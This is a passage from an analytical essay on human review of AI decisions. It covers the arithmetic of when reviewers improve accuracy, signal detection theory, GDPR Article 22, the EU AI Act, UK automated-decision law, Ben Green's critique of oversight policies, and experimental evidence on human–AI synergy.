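A reviewer who approves hundreds of AI outputs a day can easily end up taking the blame for the system's errors, because their name is on every decision even though they had only seconds to look at each. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors privacy in EU institutions, warns against using reviewers this way. It argues that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). Ben Green makes a related criticism of oversight policies.

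### How many errors a reviewer must catch

For yes/no decisions, simple arithmetic shows when a reviewer improves accuracy. Let the AI be right with probability *a*. Let the reviewer override its wrong outputs with probability *h* and its right outputs with probability *f*. Since there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always produces a right one, and overriding a right output always produces a wrong one. The final accuracy is therefore

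*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

The first term counts the right outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer corrects. Review helps only if the corrections, (1 − *a*)*h*, outnumber the new errors, *af*. Rearranged, the condition is

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. If the AI is correct nine times in ten, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one to improve accuracy.

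In an invented example, an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer wrongly overrides 5% of those, turning 45 correct answers into errors. If the reviewer also corrects half of the AI's 100 errors, the number of correct answers rises to 905. If the reviewer corrects only 30% of them, the number falls to 885, and the organisation would have done better without a reviewer. Either reviewer might seem competent to a manager, since both leave 95% of the AI's correct answers alone and correct dozens of mistakes.

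The DocBot doctor fails the test by a wider margin. If the diagnosis is yes or no, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, a doctor who always prefers their own view overrides 80% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones. That ratio is four, and it needs to be more than nine to pass.

The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve accuracy. Suppose the AI is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer corrects half the errors but overrides 5% of the right outputs. The reviewer then fixes five errors and introduces about 50, leaving about 945 cases right. Even a reviewer who corrected all ten errors would lower accuracy at that rate of mistaken overrides. To break even while correcting half the errors, the reviewer could override only about one right output in 200.

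The arithmetic leaves out reviewers' pay and the delay their checks cause. It also holds *h* and *f* fixed, although a reviewer who sees very few errors may become worse at spotting them. When there are more than two possible answers, the true condition is stricter, because a reviewer can replace a wrong output with another wrong answer.

### When some errors matter more than others

Counting every error equally is often a mistake. If leaving a wrong output in place costs *k* times as much as overriding a right one, each correction is worth *k* new errors, and the condition becomes

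*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*) ÷ *k*

A tool might screen scans for a disease where missing a case does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up test. If it clears 1,000 scans, 990 of them correctly, the same reviewer, who catches half the errors and overrides 5% of right outputs, finds five of the ten missed cases and sends about 50 healthy people for tests. The number of correct results falls to about 945, as before. But finding the five cases prevents as much harm as 100 unnecessary tests would cause, so the review is worth having. Weighting the harms this way lowers the required ratio, of the share of errors caught to the share of right outputs overridden, from 99 to about five, and this reviewer's ratio is ten.

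The harms are reversed for scans the tool has flagged as diseased. Suppose it flags 1,000 and is right about 900. The reviewer spares 50 healthy people a test but dismisses 45 patients who have the disease. The number of correct results rises from 900 to 905, but missing those 45 patients does as much harm as 900 unnecessary tests. Given these harms, the hospital should have the reviewer check the cleared scans and send every flagged patient for the test, which is the opposite of what it would do if it considered only accuracy.

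### Sending only the doubtful cases to review

Review is most likely to help where the AI is least reliable. At an accuracy of 60%, the odds that the AI is right are 1.5 to 1, so a reviewer improves accuracy if they are more than 1.5 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The weaker reviewer above, who catches 30% of errors and overrides 5% of right outputs, is six times as likely to override a wrong output.

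Suppose the AI that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right can pick out 200 doubtful ones, and that it gets 120 of those and 780 of the other 800 right. If the weaker reviewer checks only the doubtful cases, they correct 24 errors and spoil six right outputs, which brings the number of correct cases to 918. When the same person reviewed all 1,000 cases, five times as many, the number was 885.

This depends on the AI's ability to flag the outputs that are likely to be wrong. No reviewer now sees the 20 errors among the 800 confident outputs, and some of them may be serious. Cases that confuse the AI may also confuse the reviewer. If the reviewer overrode 20% of the correct outputs in the doubtful group and still caught 30% of the errors, the gain would disappear.

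Huq considers a version of this proposal in which only people just on the wrong side of a cut-off may appeal. He objects that the reviewer will still reverse some correct refusals, and that the people who appeal won't be the ones with the best claims. Automatic referral largely avoids the second problem, because nobody has to know how to appeal. The first problem remains, but the arithmetic shows that it is tolerable if the reviewer corrects enough wrong refusals.

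### Telling errors apart, and being ready to override

The rates *h* and *f* both depend on how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they override. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates these two factors. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it to study human oversight, where the signal is an error by the AI. They define sensitivity as the ability to detect errors, and response bias as the tendency to report an error given some evidence of one.

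The theory's standard model treats each output as giving the reviewer some impression that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap. The reviewer overrides when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and response bias is the position of the threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the formulas

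*d′* = z(*h*) − z(*f*)  and  *c* = −½[z(*h*) + z(*f*)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to override. The reviewer who catches half the errors and overrides 5% of right outputs has a *d′* of about 1.64. The one who catches 30% has a *d′* of about 1.12. Testers rarely have many errors to work with, so they add half to each count to avoid extreme results. Someone who catches all four planted errors gets an estimated hit rate of 4.5 out of 5.

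Telling reviewers to be more sceptical moves their threshold without improving their sensitivity. Suppose the better reviewer is warned in this way and then overrides 10% of right outputs instead of 5%. With the same *d′*, they will catch about 64 of the 100 errors instead of 50, but wrongly override 90 right outputs instead of 45. The number of correct final decisions falls from 905 to 874. More time or better information about the case might raise *d′*, so that the reviewer could catch more errors without overriding more right outputs.

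The best threshold for overriding depends on the odds that the output is wrong and how serious each kind of error is. When all errors are equally serious, the reviewer should override only if the evidence is at least *a*/(1 − *a*) times as probable when the output is wrong as when it is right, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. With a 90% accurate AI, the better reviewer would do best by overriding less often. In 1,000 outputs, they would catch about 30 errors and spoil about 14 right outputs, leaving about 916 right. With a 99% accurate AI, the same reviewer would do best by overriding about one output in 2,500. This would improve the result by only about one case in 10,000, so an organisation would struggle to justify the reviewer's salary on grounds of accuracy.

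It would also be hard to hold that reviewer responsible for the results. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses signal detection theory to calculate a person's share of responsibility when a classifier helps them decide. Someone who should almost never override the classifier has very little influence over the outcome, and blaming them for its errors would make them a moral crumple zone.

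Some reliance on the AI is therefore correct. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person who uses a classifier should have two thresholds, accepting weaker evidence of a signal when the system has raised an alert and demanding stronger evidence when it has not. For example, a faint shadow on a scan deserves more weight if a reliable tool has flagged it.

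You can't tell from accuracy alone which threshold a reviewer is using. With the 90% accurate AI, a reviewer who catches 14 errors and changes nine right outputs to wrong ones finishes with 905 right, as does the reviewer who catches 50 and spoils 45. The first leaves 86 of the AI's errors in place and adds nine, while the second leaves 50 and adds 45. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the design of an AI tool can shift people's thresholds without changing their overall performance, and that expertise in the subject does not prevent this.

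All of these calculations need a right answer to compare with. Langer and colleagues point out that, for unfair outputs, someone must first choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells a hiring tool and sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its test of fairness. It is unclear whether a reviewer at the firm using the tool must accept that test. A reviewer who interviews a minority applicant whom the tool scored just below the cut-off may have corrected an error if fairness means meeting the minimum rate, but has made one if it means interviewing whoever the tool predicts will do best.

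## What laws and policies ask of the human reviewer

Lawmakers specify when a person must be involved, what that person must know and what powers they must have. They rarely specify how many of the AI's mistakes the person must catch, and they rarely weigh the errors reviewers correct against the new ones they introduce.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan would normally qualify, but recommending a film wouldn't. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent,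 it must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human review it.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for breaking this rule. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of Article 13, which requires companies to tell people how their data is used. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed.

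The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Article 22 can be expensive for a company that has no reviewers. The harder problem is deciding how much review is enough, because a company may be able to avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve".

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year. If it automates the refusals and 500 applicants appeal, hearing the appeals at half an hour each takes 250 hours of staff time. Reading every file properly, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,670 hours. Having a clerk approve each refusal in ten seconds would take the least staff time, about 28 hours. It would also protect applicants least if it counted as human involvement, because Article 22 would then no longer oblige the lender to hear appeals.

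European regulators tried to close this loophole in their guidance on the GDPR by stating that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). The EU's Court of Justice has also widened what counts as a decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*). A credit agency therefore can't always avoid Article 22 on the grounds that a bank clerk signs the refusal.

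### The AI Act's duties on providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops or markets a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its human oversight rules cover high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the overseer of a CV-sorting tool may need less than the overseer of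 a surgical robot.

Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. But a recruiter who knows about the bias can still accept a score too readily, and Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, since the setting in which people use a tool also causes the bias.

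The deployer controls most of that setting, and its duties are in Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. In the earlier hiring example, the tool's maker would have to let recruiters see and reverse low scores, and the retailer would have to train and authorise recruiters to do so. Neither article mentions time. "Necessary support" could include a manageable caseload, but a deployer that gives each recruiter 400 applications a day breaks no explicit limit.

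The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives regulators grounds to ask for evidence that oversight works, and technical standards could set a number later.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter for the same reason as in the Utah pilot, where a second physician adds little if the same plausible output misleads both. But where the rule would be disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

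Deployers and providers don't have to meet these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. As a result, there is no enforcement record by which to judge Article 14.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so a company could not avoid the duties just by arguing that its tool advises and a person decides. The guidelines would not bind the courts even in final form. The Act exempts some tools that have little influence on decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task.

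### Why Article 14 may protect more than Article 22

If regulators accept a human review as meaningful, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer covers the decision, and the applicant loses the article's protections. Article 14 of the AI Act applies whether or not a person makes the final decision, so if the Commission's reading holds, a deployer gains nothing under that Act by adding a nominal reviewer.

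Baum and Laux give a further reason, based on how a person can cause an outcome. They compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. If the operator falls asleep, a system that needs approval stops, but one that allows thirty seconds for a veto carries on.

Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. But a person can approve a decision without understanding it, like a clerk who approves a refusal every ten seconds. Baum and Laux read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring an overseer who is in a position to correct the system and is also prepared and able to do so effectively.

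The person who makes a decision with a system's help is often also expected to catch the system's errors. A recruiter who uses a score to choose candidates, for example, is also supposed to notice when the score is wrong. If the recruiter's view of a candidate is based partly on the score, that view is a poor check on it. Baum and Laux conclude that designers have to deal with this conflict through the structure of the system and the information it provides.

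Article 22 is stronger than Article 14 in two respects. It covers significant decisions by any kind of software, including uses that the AI Act doesn't list as high-risk. It also gives the person affected a right to have a human reconsider the decision, which Article 14 doesn't. Another article of the AI Act will let some people ask what part the AI played in a decision, but someone who wants a decision reversed will still have to rely mainly on Article 22.

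### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use special category data, such as health, ethnicity or religion.

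A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, quotes the regulator describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Public Law Project, a legal charity, was more critical, telling Parliament that the bill removed, for most decisions, the existing right not to have computers decide without meaningful human involvement. Both descriptions are fair. In practice, protection now depends more on objections from the people affected, and Green points out that many of them will have neither the means nor the knowledge to object.

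The new law fixes one weakness of the EU text. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so adding a token reviewer no longer removes the safeguards. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, though anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can specify which cases count as meaningful involvement, and they could use that power to tighten the test or to accept a fairly cursory review.

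The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, proposed a more detailed test in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" means automated decision-making), a reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
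- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every person, before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement. Neither do spot checks, because nobody looks at the remaining decisions. In one of the ICO's examples of sufficient involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as frequently late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning.

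If this test applied in Utah, only the first stage of the acne pilot would pass, because in the later stages any review comes after the app has issued the prescription. If a prescription counts as a significant decision, those later prescriptions would be solely automated decisions based on health data. UK law could still allow them with the patient's explicit consent, but the company would have to let patients challenge a prescription and have a human reconsider it.

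The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls the reconsideration of a decision after it takes effect "human intervention", to distinguish it from earlier human involvement. Both roles require much the same training and authority, but a reviewer who intervenes must also consider any new evidence from the person affected. The ICO wants organisations to track how often these reviews change the result, since frequent changes may mean the system is faulty.

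Some organisations will fail the test without realising it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found employers who wrongly believed that their recruiters were making the decisions. Organisations will have to work from draft guidance on automated decisions for a while longer. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), which the new body published on 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO's undated status page, *Technology*, gives winter 2026 as the date for the final version.

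Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the police can withhold the usual safeguards for an automated decision for reasons such as preventing crime, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would apparently fall outside that definition if an officer could have stepped in but never did.

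### Green's survey of 41 policies

Most other governments that had written rules by the early 2020s made similar demands. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by their main principle. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated systems, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

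These counts partly reflect how he searched. As well as laws and official guidance, he deliberately included ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States, in criminal justice and child welfare. All ten stress discretion, and without them the group that does so would shrink from fourteen to four. Of the 23 laws and bills in the survey, 20 use the wording that is easiest to evade, a restriction on solely automated decisions.

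Outside Europe, both Kenya and South Africa had prohibited solely automated decisions by default. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making went further for federal decisions with a high impact on people. The 2021 version, which Green quotes, required specific points for human intervention and a final decision made by a human. A 2020 Washington State law let agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

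Green argues that such policies have two flaws. The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't affect many of the most disputed government tools, because an official already makes the final decision. He cites evidence that officials with discretion tend to follow bad advice and override good advice. Explanations of an algorithm's output, which policymakers hope will make review meaningful, can increase people's trust in wrong outputs. Green acknowledges a partial exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Whether the general pattern holds depends on the experiments and field records.

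One of his points doesn't depend on them. Some guidance treats a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is in effect automated. But with a 99% accurate AI, the better reviewer in the earlier arithmetic should override only about one output in 2,500. An inspector who saw 99.96% agreement would reasonably suspect that the reviewer was approving outputs without checking them. If the reviewer disagreed more often to satisfy the inspector, accuracy would fall. Inspectors would learn more from a record of what the reviewer looked at than from the agreement rate.

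The second flaw, according to Green, is that a promise of human review makes bad algorithms seem acceptable. It also moves responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it, who can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when deciding sentences. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, so it required that judges receive a list of these concerns and relied on their discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, since a tool that can't change any sentence has no use. This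 is a little unfair, because a court can allow a tool to influence sentences and also find that it made no difference to one of them. But his main objection still holds, because warning judges about COMPAS did nothing to make it more accurate.

After Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief shifted the blame to the investigators. He said the technology hadn't failed and faulted a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The investigators did make a serious mistake, but the chief had chosen to give them a system that, Green writes, he himself admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

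### Humanwashing and public reassurance

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word for language about human involvement that is meant to make a system look as good as possible. They compare it to greenwashing, in which companies understate the harm they do to the environment. They think the word "loop" makes humanwashing easier because it has two meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop means giving them information, usually without expecting them to act, whereas a control loop ends in an action. A company can therefore imply that someone controls a system when that person only receives information from it.

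The paper is an argument about language and doesn't measure how often companies do this. It still offers useful advice, which is that anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" should ask how the human affects decisions and what evidence shows it. Wilson and colleagues also point out that vagueness can bring legal advantages. They cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role.

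Some experimental evidence suggests that a nominal human reviewer would reassure people. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated full automation as less fair than even an arrangement with little human involvement, partly because of how accurate they expected each to be. They had only read descriptions, so a reviewer who did nothing useful would presumably have reassured them too, as long as the description didn't reveal it. The experiment can't show whether the reassurance would last once people learned how little the reviewer did.

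Agencies use human review to reassure people. According to Green, Allegheny County answered concerns about its child-welfare algorithm by stressing that supervisors have "full discretion". Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics objected, the service described it as merely a "second opinion" that staff must review. That reassurance is justified only if staff correct the algorithm's errors, because job seekers are no safer if staff mostly accept its output.

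### Institutional oversight, and replies to Green

Green proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm and win public approval before using it. He doesn't want governments to remove human reviewers and let algorithms run alone.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was, and Green includes police facial recognition among these. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can largely make the decision, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In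 the cases between, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit. The agency must also test any proposed human review before use and plan how to monitor it afterwards.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's model for local governments is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how it addressed them in the final rule.

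Green complained in 2022 that no policy defined meaningful oversight. The ICO's five draft criteria go a long way towards defining it, and they show that standards for human review can be made specific. An inspector can check whether a reviewer had the file, had the authority to change the result, and looked at the case before the decision took effect. Such checks make it harder to pass off a rubber stamp as human review, but they cover the reviewer's opportunity and effort rather than the quality of the decisions. A reviewer could satisfy all five criteria and still spoil ten correct outputs for every error corrected.

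Defenders can also reply that review has purposes besides accuracy, such as hearing appeals. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction or decision, and most of his evidence concerns the quality of that judgement. He partly agrees with the defenders, accepting that ethical and contextual decisions need human judgement, but he concludes that governments should usually keep algorithms out of such decisions. His conclusion works well for criminal sentencing but less well for benefits, where rules may settle most cases and someone still has to listen to a claimant whose record is wrong.

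Green argues for institutional oversight from principle and from similar procedures elsewhere, without trials showing that it reduces harm. An agency that writes its own justification has a reason to choose tests that make its system look good, and a council may approve a popular tool that treats a minority badly. Leaving people to decide alone can also make decisions worse. Green cites studies in which algorithms predicted more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Even so, his proposal would make leaders defend their choice of system in public before anyone is harmed, which a requirement for human review alone does not do.

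## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

To find out whether a reviewer improves on an AI, researchers need to measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do with the AI's help, all on the same kind of case. Many experiments don't measure the AI alone, so they can detect augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, but not synergy, where the person with AI also does better than the AI alone.

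A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool for doctors who now work unaided would care mainly about augmentation. If it could let the tool diagnose patients by itself, it would also need to know about synergy. Without synergy, either the doctors or the tool alone would be at least as accurate as the two together, and the hospital would need some other reason to combine them.

### What 106 experiments found

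*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 were kept. These reported 106 experiments and provided 370 effect sizes, each measuring the difference between two conditions. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are directly relevant to keeping a human in the loop.

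Some experiments measured accuracy, and others measured error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *s* is the standard deviation, and *J* is a factor slightly below one that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. With 20 participants in total, *J* reduces the result by about 4%. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

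The average effect for augmentation was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.74. The average for synergy was −0.23. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, people with AI would score 6.4 points more than people alone, but 2.3 points less than whichever of the two did better alone. The synergy results varied a great deal between kinds of experiment:

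| Experiments | Synergy (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the creation result comes from only 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero, so it does not establish synergy. It also gives little support to the case for human review, because accepting or overriding an AI's output is a decision task.

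The result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the two together outperformed either alone. Where the AI did better, its help improved people's performance a lot (augmentation was 0.74), but they would have done better still by leaving the decision to the AI. Very roughly, the help closed a little over half the gap between people's performance alone and the AI's.

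Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

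If people and the AI made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would judge 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the bird images correctly. Someone who always knew which to believe would reach those scores. Participants working with the AI achieved most of the possible improvement on the bird images, but scored four percentage points below the AI alone on the hotel reviews.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, since someone who scores 55% on a yes/no question about whether reviews are fake can barely tell the difference, and so has little basis for judging whether the AI is right. There may also be a simpler reason. A person who is better than the AI can do as well as the better of the two just by keeping their own answer, whereas a person who is worse has to give up their own answer in most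 disagreements.

The synergy test is somewhat harsh, because it compares the combination with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. An organisation choosing between them may not know in advance which that will be. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that the test can undervalue a person who prevents rare but very serious mistakes, because it usually counts all errors equally.

They also warn that researchers may have chosen tasks and procedures unlike those used in practice. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. In most of the others, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, which wastes effort if they are better at different parts.

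### Whether the experiments gave people a fair chance

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments understated how well people could do. They re-examined all 74 studies to see what participants had been able to learn. In a typical study, participants did 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no outcome feedback, meaning they were never told which answers were right. Only 10 studies gave such feedback. Without it, participants can hardly discover that the AI is reliable on one kind of case and poor on another.

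Feedback seemed to matter most where the AI also explained its output. Explanations were associated with positive synergy (0.30) when people also got feedback and negative synergy (−0.31) when they did not. Where the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference. Explanations may persuade people whether or not the AI is right, and feedback would then help them learn which ones to believe.

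The evidence for this is thin. The estimate of 0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The difference between the two groups is about 0.60, with an interval that starts at zero. The comparison is also correlational. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or more motivated people. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other factors the original review considered, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 models. This makes some rival explanations less likely, but trials that vary feedback directly would be much better evidence.

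The analysis may understate what people can learn. Most studies reported only an average over the whole session, which mixes the early cases, when participants knew nothing about the AI, with the later ones. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies, in which participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from.

Even if feedback works, many reviewers can't get it. A lender doesn't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a recruiter never sees a rejected candidate do the job. Feedback is more practical in medicine, where a later test sometimes reveals the right answer.

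Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if it gave them enough information to work out the best decision. They examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in human judgement. Only ten gave participants enough information, and three of those did so only in some conditions.

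In one of their examples, an imagined experiment, participants decide whether to book a flight after seeing its details and an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed. They lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. The researchers tell them that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed.

That omission can change the best answer. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a flight that the AI flags has an 80% chance of delay, and the participant should turn it down. If only ten in every 100 flights are delayed, the AI will flag eight of those ten but also 18 of the 90 punctual ones. A flagged flight then has only a 31% chance of delay, and the participant should book it. Someone who books a flagged flight may be ignoring good advice or may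 reasonably believe that most flights are punctual, and the researchers can't tell which.

Hullman and colleagues also object to scoring people by how things turned out. A person who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well, even if it stays dry.

These are good reasons to distrust many claims that people are biased, but weaker reasons to distrust the comparison of accuracy. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show whether access to an AI raises or lowers accuracy, whatever participants knew. Real reviewers often lack the same information. A recruiter who sees only a score may not know how many low-scoring applicants would have done well. The pooled results therefore describe fairly well what happens when people get an AI's output with little guidance, but they don't show the best that people could do.

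### How radiologists combine an AI's view with their own

An experiment with radiologists shows in more detail how the benefit of an AI can disappear. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI's estimate was based only on the X-ray. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

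The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one X-ray with a condition and one without, it would give the higher probability to the one with the condition about 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the radiologist's assessment and the AI's would have raised this to about 88%. But seeing the AI's estimate did not make radiologists more accurate on average, and it made them about 4% slower. Clinical history did help, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%.

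The radiologists weren't ignoring the AI, as their estimates moved towards it. Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two mistakes, which they identify by fitting an equation to the radiologists' answers:

log odds with AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds from own reading)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that they don't. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more probable its output is if the condition is present than if it is absent. A radiologist who combined the information correctly would count only what the AI added to their own reading, and *b* and *d* would both equal one. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

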